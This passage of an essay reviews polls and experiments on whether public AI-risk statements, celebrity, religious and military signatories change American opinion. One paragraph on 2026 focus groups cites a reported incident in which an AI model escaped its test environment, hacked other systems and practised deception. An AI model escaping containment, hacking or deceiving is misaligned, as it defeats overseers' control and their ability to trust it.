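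For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent wrote that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones. Another 23 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought it was not a threat yet. One person said they had written a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Only 3 per cent dismissed the danger as science fiction.

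Many of the objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one respondent wrote. Some of these people might support action on AI, since they rejected only the ranking they thought the statement made. The word "alongside" is ambiguous and seems to have confused some of the public. Rethink Priorities suggested that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, but it did not test the sentence without them, so nobody knows whether a different wording would have persuaded these people.

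### How the question changes the answer

Polls about the Pause letter show how much results can depend on the question. In April 2023 YouGov tried three versions of a question about the letter and found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause, while 19 to 23 per cent opposed it. Rethink Priorities ran a similar poll of 2,444 adults the same month. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

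Elsey and Moss changed the question in two ways. To put less pressure on respondents to agree, they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000. They also described the opposing view of other technology leaders. They thought this more neutral wording might explain the lower support. It may explain part of the difference, but one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still found 60 per cent support. The two organisations polled different samples, which could account for some of the gap.

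The choice of answers can matter even more. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked 300 Americans that April whether AI labs should pause for six months. On average, 24 per cent said yes and 37 per cent chose "maybe". A campaigner could truthfully report that 61 per cent were open to a pause, and an opponent that less than a quarter wanted one. The sample was small and the group did not adjust it to match the population, but a better sample would leave the "maybe" answers just as open to interpretation.

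Descriptions of AI also affect how people answer polls. In early 2023, Monmouth University pollsters described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, Elsey and Moss used a different description and offered more answers, and the figure was 48 per cent.

Polls are still useful despite such differences. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five good surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that all leaned negative. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. YouGov and Rethink Priorities both found at least twice as many supporters as opponents of a pause, and that shared result is more reliable than any single percentage.

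### The claim that 95 per cent reject a race

Max Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race is based on a Future of Life Institute poll on superintelligence, in which 5 per cent backed the status quo. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online for the poll between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

The rest of the poll contradicts him. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorted people by their views on "superhuman AI". Most of them, 64 per cent, wanted it only after somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, or never. But 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning they thought companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and those who wanted it as quickly as possible can hardly be against a race. Another 16 per cent had ambiguous views, and the remaining 4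 per cent presumably didn't know.

Another of the firm's results also suggests that the 5 per cent figure for people who accept the status quo is too low. The firm gave people a short test on what AI can already do, and 15 per cent of them got a low score. Of this group, 39 per cent supported "unrestricted development" of advanced AI, which is about 6 per cent of the whole sample (0.39 × 0.15) before counting anybody with a better score. The comparison is imperfect because this question covered advanced AI in general and people could support several approaches at once.

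Tegmark could have said that opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions outnumber supporters by four to one, which is already a large margin. The 64 per cent include the 30 per cent of adults who think nobody should ever build it, so only about a third of adults want what the Statement's signatories asked for, a prohibition that can end.

The respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI, a subject they may never have thought about. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers expected the technology to arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI. This is a reasonable way to explain an unfamiliar subject, but the results show what people think after a briefing rather than what they thought before it. A simpler question can produce a larger majority. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*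 (Cawley, 2026) reported that 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI until they can control it.

### Attempts to measure changed minds

To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. They can ask the same people their views before and after the message, or give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with a group that didn't get it. The second method is better because people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find.

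Rethink Priorities happened to ask Americans how much they worried about AI in daily life six weeks before the extinction statement and again three days after it, in June. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 per cent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 per cent. A random respondent from the June poll would be more worried than one from the earlier poll 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The statement was front-page news that week, so any immediate effect on worry was tiny. It may have had a slower effect, but that would be impossible to separate from the effect of everything else people heard about AI.

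Messages have larger effects when researchers make people pay attention to them. *Paper Summary* (Otto 2023) describes an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read one article or watched one video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent to 20.3 per cent. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The researchers did not check whether the increase lasted.

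In April 2023 the group tested seven more media items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, with the largest increase after an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two other items came out of the debate over the Pause letter: a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, who had helped to shape the letter, and a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus. After each interview, 54 per cent of viewers wanted labs to pause for six months. Across all the items, average support for a pause rose from 24 to 39 per cent.

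These are big changes for a few minutes of television or reading, but the experiments had no control group. Some of the increase may reflect participants' politeness towards researchers who had obviously just shown them something alarming. The group also counted how many participants ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction, and treated those who ranked it lower as showing no effect. By that method, a message that changed nobody's mind could look effective if some people gave a different answer the second time.

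A later experiment avoided this problem. A master's student at Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one began with fear and ended with hope. The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. People found the frightening article less credible, but were more likely to favour a six-month pause after reading it.

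The student warned that the analysis tested too many things at once, so the details may not hold up. Still, the comparison with a control group is decent evidence that an article can change what people say about AI risk, at least for a few minutes. The effect of the extinction statement is harder to judge, because it is a one-sentence warning with no explanation. Its tone resembles that of the frightening article, but it doesn't make any solution seem likely to work, and the student found that this was important for winning support for regulation.

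In a talk at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes and then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised objections. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

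The median exaggerates the change. People chose from broad ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle choose the next range. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Agreement with the extinction statement could hardly increase, as it was already at 93 per cent before Soares spoke.

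Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. If this pattern holds generally, statements are most likely to persuade people who are new to the issue. But those people are also the least likely to come across a statement, and a headline gives them far less information than an hour of argument would.

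News coverage usually includes critics as well, and AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests that this could matter a great deal. In a small first poll, AI Impacts showed people an argument for AI risk with counterarguments underneath; 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. Forty people are too few to settle the question, and at Harvard estimates still rose despite Kestin's objections. But experiments that show only the warning probably overstate the effect of a statement that is reported alongside criticism.

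### Whether the names make a difference

All these experiments tested arguments, articles or talks, whereas the distinctive feature of a public risk statement is its list of signatories. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied whether people saw the signatories of an AI statement. Researchers could easily do this by showing everyone the extinction statement, giving half of them the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the company leaders, and comparing the two halves. They would need about 1,500 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference in agreement. That total of 3,000 is not many more than Rethink Priorities polled in 2023. The experiment would be worth funding for organisers who spend months recruiting signatories.

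YouGov asked about the Pause letter in three ways, and only one version mentioned that it had more than 1,000 signatories. Support varied by no more than 3 points between the versions. This is weak evidence that mentioning a large number of signatories does not strongly affect support, though the versions differed in other ways too.

Some experiments have varied who delivers a message about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one in which 2,142 Americans read that AI was good or bad for the environment, in a message attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Another group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a journalist. The positive message raised it by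 about 20 points in both cases. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the wish to own an AI-enabled fridge.

The experiment was large and preregistered, so the messenger effect really was small in this case. The result may not apply to extinction warnings, however. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both groups knew that the claim came from science. Most people can also imagine a data centre using electricity without needing to trust anybody, but they have little except other people's judgment to go on when told that a future machine could end humanity. Who makes the claim should therefore matter more for extinction warnings, if it matters anywhere.

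In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) also randomised both the message and its source, using stories about racial bias, jobs and language models. In *Data for*, Zhang (2026) showed 635 Chinese adults a social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Such designs can separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message, but they test single sources, whereas organisers of recent statements have tried to bring together signatories who normally disagree. Experiments with famous, religious and military endorsers on other issues come closer to testing that kind of alliance.

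AI Impacts, Katja Grace's organisation, tested whether it helps to tell people what experts believe. Its main poll divided 500 people among eleven arguments, about 45 for each, and the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates of the danger. It did worse than an irrelevant argument about AI and music that AI Impacts had included as a control. The result surprised the organisation, because campaigners constantly appeal to experts.

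A reader of the poll pointed out that the argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median respondent had already put the danger at 11 per cent before reading it. This is a good explanation, because people who learn that experts are less worried than they are may sensibly become less worried. The poll was informal and the groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. But any organiser who quoted the surveys of AI researchers, whose median answer was also 5 per cent, would face the same problem, which a statement avoids by giving no number.

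### What climate research suggests

The closest substitute for the missing experiment is research on climate change. For over a decade, psychologists have tested a short message saying that about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Most people underestimate this agreement. One theory is that correcting the mistake makes people more certain that warming is real, which makes them more worried and therefore more willing to support action.

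The first step works much better than the others. In an experiment published in 2024 with more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries, researchers showed the message to some of them. On the measure that Rethink Priorities used for worry, a person who had read the message gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than a person who had not about 63 per cent of the time. For belief that climate change is real and for worry about it, the figure was 51 to 53 per cent. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, although some earlier American experiments had found one. Adding that most climate scientists consider the situation a crisis made no difference.

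If AI statements work like the climate message, they should be quite good at convincing people that serious scientists are worried, but poor at getting them to demand a new law. The Center for AI Safety claimed roughly this for its own statement, which was meant to make experts' concern visible. The climate research also gives some reason for optimism, because the message worked better on people who had not heard it before and on those who distrusted climate scientists.

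However, the AI statements may change opinion less than messages about the climate consensus, for two reasons. Climate researchers can quote a figure of 97 per cent agreement because they have surveyed the field, whereas a list of signatories doesn't show what share of researchers agree. The climate message also corrects a common mistake, because people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, whereas the public's typical estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is already higher than the researchers'.

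AI campaigners probably have less to fear from stating the experts' view too firmly than from one party adopting it and the other rejecting it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns them against forceful argument, pointing out that about half the American public became more sceptical about climate change while climate scientists were converging. That history is correct, but party leaders took opposite sides on climate policy in those years, and voters tend to follow their own party. The 27-country experiment found no sign that the message itself drives people away, including those on the right.

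### Whom people trust on AI

Signatories' names can help a statement only if the audience trusts them. When Bryson Gillette asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, AI researchers at universities and international bodies were trusted most, and researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were also fairly widely trusted. One in five respondents trusted nobody. That share was 35 per cent among people who had never used AI and 29 per cent among conservatives, so a list of professors will fail to persuade many people.

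The Existential Risk Observatory noticed that media items tended to have larger effects when they came from an outlet that participants trusted. More than 80 per cent had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, and around 58 per cent in Fox News, whose items raised concern less. But the items differed in content and length, and only 50 people saw each one, so the outlets' reputations may explain little of the difference.

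A panel of American adults rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general from 2023 to 2025, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. The gap came mainly from a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology affected opinions of AI scientists less than opinions of the other two groups.

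Low ratings for prudence would do more harm to an AI scientist who promised that everything was under control than to one who warned of danger. Someone who thinks AI science has unintended consequences already partly agrees with Hinton's warning, and may find him more believable because he is criticising his own field. Ideology also affects views of AI scientists less than views of climate scientists. This helps organisers who rely on AI scientists, because their warnings may have a better chance of persuading Republicans.

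### Whether people rank the issue higher

Agreement matters little to politicians if voters don't care much about the issue. In April 2023, three weeks after the widely publicised Pause letter, Elsey and Moss asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4 per cent picked AI, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that the statements have failed to make the issue more important to people. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the Pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots caused an obvious rise. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate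 change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

The search data come about as close as anybody has to measuring whether people notice statements, but they are crude. A person who hears on the radio that scientists fear extinction may not look it up, and one who does might type "is AI dangerous" rather than search for the statement. The data do show that the statements did not prompt the kind of public curiosity that the suicides did.

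Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025, the two days before the launch of the Superintelligence Statement. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

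The result is plausible, but it does not justify the paper's conclusion that extinction messages are "ineffective". The method only compares messages with each other, so one theme would come last even if all six moved people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, and the researchers admit that a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health. Most importantly, people are not very good at predicting what would make them write to a politician.

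The authors also have an interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI through everyday concerns, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They recommend the kind of campaign that their employers run. The paper warrants as much caution as the poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned on its own proposal.

Independent evidence supports part of their argument. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an individual victim increased it more than stories about statistics, because readers found them more vivid. A one-sentence statement doesn't tell a story, and extinction has no individual victims yet, so organisers who want the issue to matter more to voters may need something besides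 statements, such as the videos that Team Human's creators make. They can still mention extinction, since warnings about it don't seem to distract people from AI's present harms, according to University of Zurich research that Huber reported.

### Opinion in late 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI since the first statements. In 2023, 46 per cent told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. By the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions and pollsters differ, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 27-point difference. People were still much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other than about this threat. Other polls that autumn found the same unease, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect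 big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported the same trend.

Opinions about the speed of AI, the subject of both the Pacing letter and the Team Human statement, hardly changed in 2026, although the campaigns were busier that year than ever before. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of adults held that view in February. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent on a similar question in early May. By the autumn the Pacing letter had come out, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 per cent in a new poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

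The three pollsters asked slightly different questions, so their results can't rule out a change of a few points in public opinion, but they make a large one unlikely. Perhaps most of the people who could be convinced that AI is moving too fast already believed it. In that case, the Pacing letter and Team Human were useful mainly for showing politicians what the public already thought.

Public opinion is moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. That position is closer to the Team Human statement than to a prohibition. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Voters who share both aims might support a statement like the Pro-Human AI Declaration without being especially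 afraid of extinction.

Polls also show signs of the partisan split that worries some campaigners. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. The parties had been much closer in the spring on the pace of AI, which 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought was too fast.

Even where concern about AI has clearly grown, many things other than the statements could explain the increase. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier, but workers can develop that fear without an open letter. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI without prompting as a possible cause of extinction rose from about 7 per cent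 in December 2022 to about 12 per cent in April 2023. The Pause letter came out during that period, but the group thought that publicity about ChatGPT might explain the increase, and at least 80 per cent of its participants had heard of ChatGPT.

Events may be more persuasive than warnings. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced these with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. People who had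 dismissed talk of future dangers as scaremongering began to take it seriously.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole result. Still, the result gives organisers reason to doubt that three chief executives are ideal signatories. It also suggests that people can support regulation without fearing a catastrophe, because participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared one.

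Incidents make it harder to measure the effect of statements, because organisers tend to publish when AI is already in the news. Concern may then rise after a launch even though it would have risen anyway. Pollsters could measure the effect better by asking the same question every week and looking for a jump at the launch, or by comparing people exposed to a campaign with similar people who weren't. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertisements suited the second method because they ran in only five states. If concern had risen by 6 points in those states and by 4 points in similar states without the advertisements, the best estimate of their effect would be 2 points. A public statement is harder to study this way because its launch reaches the whole country at once.

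## What celebrities, religious leaders and former officials add

Prince Harry's signature on the Superintelligence Statement could help the campaign, though it is no evidence about superintelligence, because he knows no more about the subject than most people do. A famous name may get a statement into the news, or bring it to people who never read about science. A signature can also show conservatives, Catholics or soldiers that somebody like them holds the view. When people who normally disagree sign the same text, readers may be surprised enough to take it seriously.

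Researchers have tested most of these effects, though on elections and climate change rather than on AI statements.

### Famous names in the headlines

The Duke and Duchess of Sussex clearly attracted editors. Of six headlines about the launch that singled out particular signatories, only two mentioned AI scientists. Bloomberg put Geoffrey Hinton next to Prince Harry, and The Daily Beast led with the "godfathers of AI". Engadget, Gizmodo and Transformer chose from Harry, Meghan, Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and the Pope's adviser. The headline of Dupré's article, *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, also left out the scientists.

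Critics of celebrity campaigning worry that famous people push experts out of the coverage. In this small sample, that happened mainly in the headlines. Dupré quoted Yoshua Bengio at length and no entertainers, and The Daily Beast quoted Bengio and Stuart Russell, so readers of either article could learn what the scientists thought. Gizmodo's headline, however, was about a prince and a populist broadcaster joining forces.

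The campaign might have made the news without the Sussexes. The Pause letter and the extinction statement were front-page stories in 2023, though few entertainers had signed them. But powerful chatbots were new then, and by late 2025 editors had seen several open letters about AI, so the organisers may have needed more help to get the same attention.

Attention of this kind also fades. Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson, who study celebrity campaigning, found that two-thirds of British people could not connect any celebrity with any of seven charities, though most had heard of the charities.

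### Oprah Winfrey and the 2008 primaries

The best-known evidence that a celebrity can change what people do comes from Oprah Winfrey, the host of a hugely popular American talk show, who endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination in May 2007. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes*, estimated that she won him 1,015,559 votes in the 2008 primaries, more than his lead over Hillary Clinton in the places they studied.

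Garthwaite and Moore compared Obama's share of the vote in 2,610 counties with the circulation of Winfrey's magazine, which they used as a measure of how many fans she had in each county. They chose circulation figures from 2005 so that nobody could have subscribed because of Obama, and adjusted for race, age, sex, income, education and other differences, including differences between states. They did not rely on asking voters, who are poor judges of what influences them. In a 2007 Pew poll, 69 per cent of people said that Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, yet 60 per cent thought it would help Obama.

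In states that held primary elections, Obama's share of the vote was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties where the magazine's circulation was 10 per cent higher. If that relationship holds all the way down to zero circulation, he would have received about 3.4 points less without any Winfrey fans. Around 35 million people voted in the primaries, so this amounts to about 1.2 million votes, which is close to the published total. Turnout was also higher where the magazine sold well, so some of the extra votes may have come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

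Garthwaite and Moore gave several reasons to doubt that Winfrey's readers preferred Obama anyway, an objection that several commentators raised when the study first circulated, according to CBS News. High circulation of Winfrey's magazine was not associated with more votes for Obama in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, or for Democrats in the Senate elections of 2002 to 2006. Other women's magazines did not show the same pattern, and Obama did worse in counties where *Self* sold well. After the endorsement, donations to his campaign also rose more in counties with many Winfrey readers than elsewhere.

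The 2004 check is the weaker one because Illinois has only 102 counties and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The check on donations is better because it compares the same counties before and after the endorsement. Together, the results are decent evidence that Winfrey helped Obama, but the figure of a million depends on her magazine's circulation being unrelated to other reasons for liking him.

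Winfrey is also close to the best possible case for celebrity influence. She had never endorsed a candidate before, and her audience was used to acting on her advice. *Anna Karenina* sold about 12,000 copies in the twelve weeks before she chose it for her book club and 643,000 in the twelve weeks after. By contrast, endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates in a 2010 North Carolina State University study, according to KQED.

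Johannes Knoll and Jörg Matthes (2017) combined 46 studies of celebrity endorsements, with 10,357 participants, covering products, political candidates and health campaigns. The effects on attitudes ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Celebrities did best when they suited what they were endorsing, but did worse than quality seals or awards. This suggests that an actor who objects to AI imitating actors is a better signatory than one with no connection to the subject.

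A famous signatory probably helps an AI statement less than these results suggest. Winfrey's fans had to choose between two candidates with similar policies on a fixed day, and many of them were going to vote anyway. Prince Harry's admirers would have to form a view on a policy they may never have heard of, and he lacks the daily contact Winfrey had with her audience.

### Online creators and Team Human

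YouTube creators are more like Winfrey than most film stars are, because they talk to the same people every week and their viewers often feel they know them. They can also reach far more people than a campaign group by itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, one of Hank Green's science channels, which had 1.8 million views.

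Some of these viewers would be hard to reach any other way. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her audience was about 70 per cent women and included many people from the African diaspora. She was taking part in an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that trained creators and required them to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

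View counts alone don't show that anybody was persuaded, but one large experiment suggests that creators can persuade people. Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged randomly chosen Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow left-leaning creators for five months, and the participants' policy views moved to the left. Per video, creators who seldom discussed politics were at least as persuasive as those who specialised in it. This is encouraging for Team Human, most of whose creators make videos about science, games or family life. However, the participants saw political material repeatedly, and a creator who mentions a petition once may have much less effect.

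Team Human plans to send each viewer's signature to that viewer's representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. On its website, the campaign also lists further actions for signers and invites other creators to join.

This is a sensible way to use a large audience, since a member of Congress can ignore a YouTuber more easily than a voter. But congressional staff tend to give less weight to identical messages than to personal ones, so a forwarded signature is a fairly weak form of contact. Viewers who also phone or write in their own words would help the campaign more.

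Team Human advertises the creators' "300M+ subscribers", which is a poor measure of how many people it can mobilise. Mark Rober alone accounts for more than a quarter of them. The total counts someone who follows five of the channels five times, and many subscribers no longer watch. Several of the biggest channels make gaming or family videos, so many of their viewers are probably too young to vote. Some viewers may also live in countries whose governments have little influence over advanced AI.

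The number of signatures will be more informative. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, Team Human would collect 300,000, slightly fewer than the 340,000 that Ekō had gathered for its own petition by September. It is too early to tell whether the campaign has changed any legislator's position. A good first test would be whether the legislators who received the most signatures became more likely to support a slowdown than similar legislators who received few.

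### Pope Francis on the climate

Religious leaders have a different advantage, which is that many of their followers already accept their authority on moral questions, including people who distrust scientists or the political left. The best evidence on whether this authority changes opinion concerns *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment. An encyclical is a long letter of religious teaching that carries a lot of weight in the Catholic Church. Climate campaigners hoped it would win over conservative Catholics in the United States.

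Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than 2,700 Americans before and after Pope Francis published his encyclical on climate change. People who had heard of the encyclical were more divided about climate change than people who hadn't, but no more concerned overall. Knowing about it went with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics also thought the Pope less credible on the climate than liberal Catholics did, and seem to have resolved the conflict between their church and their politics by discounting what he said.

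The study doesn't prove that the encyclical divided people, because the people who heard about it weren't chosen at random. People who follow the news are usually more partisan, and they were also more likely to know what the Pope had written. Some of the extra division probably existed before he wrote it.

Other researchers found more encouraging results. In a poll by George Mason and Yale universities that autumn, after the Pope visited the United States, 35 per cent of Catholics and 17 per cent of all Americans said his position had influenced their views on global warming. Worry about the climate had also risen since the spring. But people who said they were influenced may already have agreed with him, and other events in those months may have contributed to the rise in worry. In an experiment, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed some Americans a photograph of Francis before asking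 them about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue. The effect was real but modest, and it concerned how people thought about the problem rather than whether they would support a law.

A pope who speaks about AI might do better than *Laudato Si'* did on climate change in 2015. By then, American politicians had been fighting about the climate for two decades, so conservatives had a party position to defend. In 2026, AI had only begun to divide the two parties' voters. If that division deepens, a religious warning about AI could split people as *Laudato Si'* may have done.

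### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on 25 May 2026, and devoted it to AI. He argued that AI is not a morally neutral tool, so people should care how developers design it as well as how others use it (Brockhaus, 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*). He warned of a "culture of power" and asked developers and society to adopt "shared standards of social justice". He also urged lawmakers to create "adequate regulatory tools" (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). He wanted the technology to work for all of humanity and not for a powerful few.

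These themes are closer to the Pro-Human AI Declaration than to the extinction statement. They are also easier to preach about. A priest can talk about justice and dignity at work without explaining how a machine might escape human control, and parishioners can agree without deciding how likely that is. But many people who support the Pope's position will be thinking of jobs and children rather than superintelligence, which is a drawback for those campaigning against it.

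The technology industry did not treat the encyclical as an attack. Leo presented it himself, though popes usually leave that to cardinals, and Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas* notes that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended. By September, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the document (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). The headline of America Magazine's *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026) also lists theologians and young Catholics among the encyclical's admirers.

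Flores wrote in June that policymakers in Congress and the state legislatures had also welcomed the Pope's call. Catholic policy experts told her that the encyclical was coming up in discussions of online child safety and worker protections.

These reports may overstate the Pope's influence on politicians. All three appeared in Catholic publications, and experts who lobby for Catholic positions have an interest in saying that politicians listen to him. Politicians were already working on child safety and jobs before he wrote about them. Praise for the encyclical is also weak evidence of influence, because Gates can agree that AI should serve everyone without giving anything up, whereas a congressman who votes for a strict law may lose donors. A legislator who changed position, or a bill that gained Catholic sponsors after May, would be better evidence.

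No pollster seems to have published a survey designed to compare opinion before and after the encyclical. General polls show no sign of a large effect, since Americans were no more likely in the autumn than in early May to say AI was moving too fast.

Such polls could miss a change among Catholics, who are only about a fifth of American adults. If the encyclical had raised concern by 10 points among Catholics and not at all among others, the national figure would have risen by only 2. A pollster would need to follow Catholics and non-Catholics separately and ask whether each person had heard of the document. Even then, comparing people who had heard of it with those who hadn't can mislead, as the case of *Laudato Si'* shows.

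The Pope may have influence that polls of individuals don't measure. The Catholic Church has schools, hospitals, universities and bishops who meet politicians regularly, and an encyclical gives all of them a text to work from for years. A celebrity who signs a statement usually has no such institutions to promote it. The Pope's adviser Paolo Benanti signed the Superintelligence Statement seven months before the encyclical, but there is no evidence that his signature led to it.

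### Generals, Republicans and unlikely allies

Retired officers are useful to campaigners because Americans trust the armed forces more than most institutions. James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver tested whether this trust could sway voters during the 2012 presidential election. They told some voters that most soldiers and veterans supported Obama, and others that most supported his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney. Neither claim had a reliable effect on voters as a whole, but the claim about Obama helped him among some independents. Voters generally expect soldiers to lean Republican, so military support for Obama may have been news to them.

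The same researchers later found that military leaders were more persuasive when they opposed a war than when they supported one. Support for using force abroad fell by about 7 percentage points when people heard that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers, were against it, and rose by about 3 when they heard that the chiefs were in favour. This is mildly encouraging for AI campaigners, whose military signatories are also warning against something. But the experiment concerned serving officers on the subject they know best. Admiral Mike Mullen, who once chaired the Joint Chiefs, retired in 2011 and has no particular expertise in AI, so his opinion deserves more weight on whether a ban would weaken American security than on whether superintelligence is controllable.

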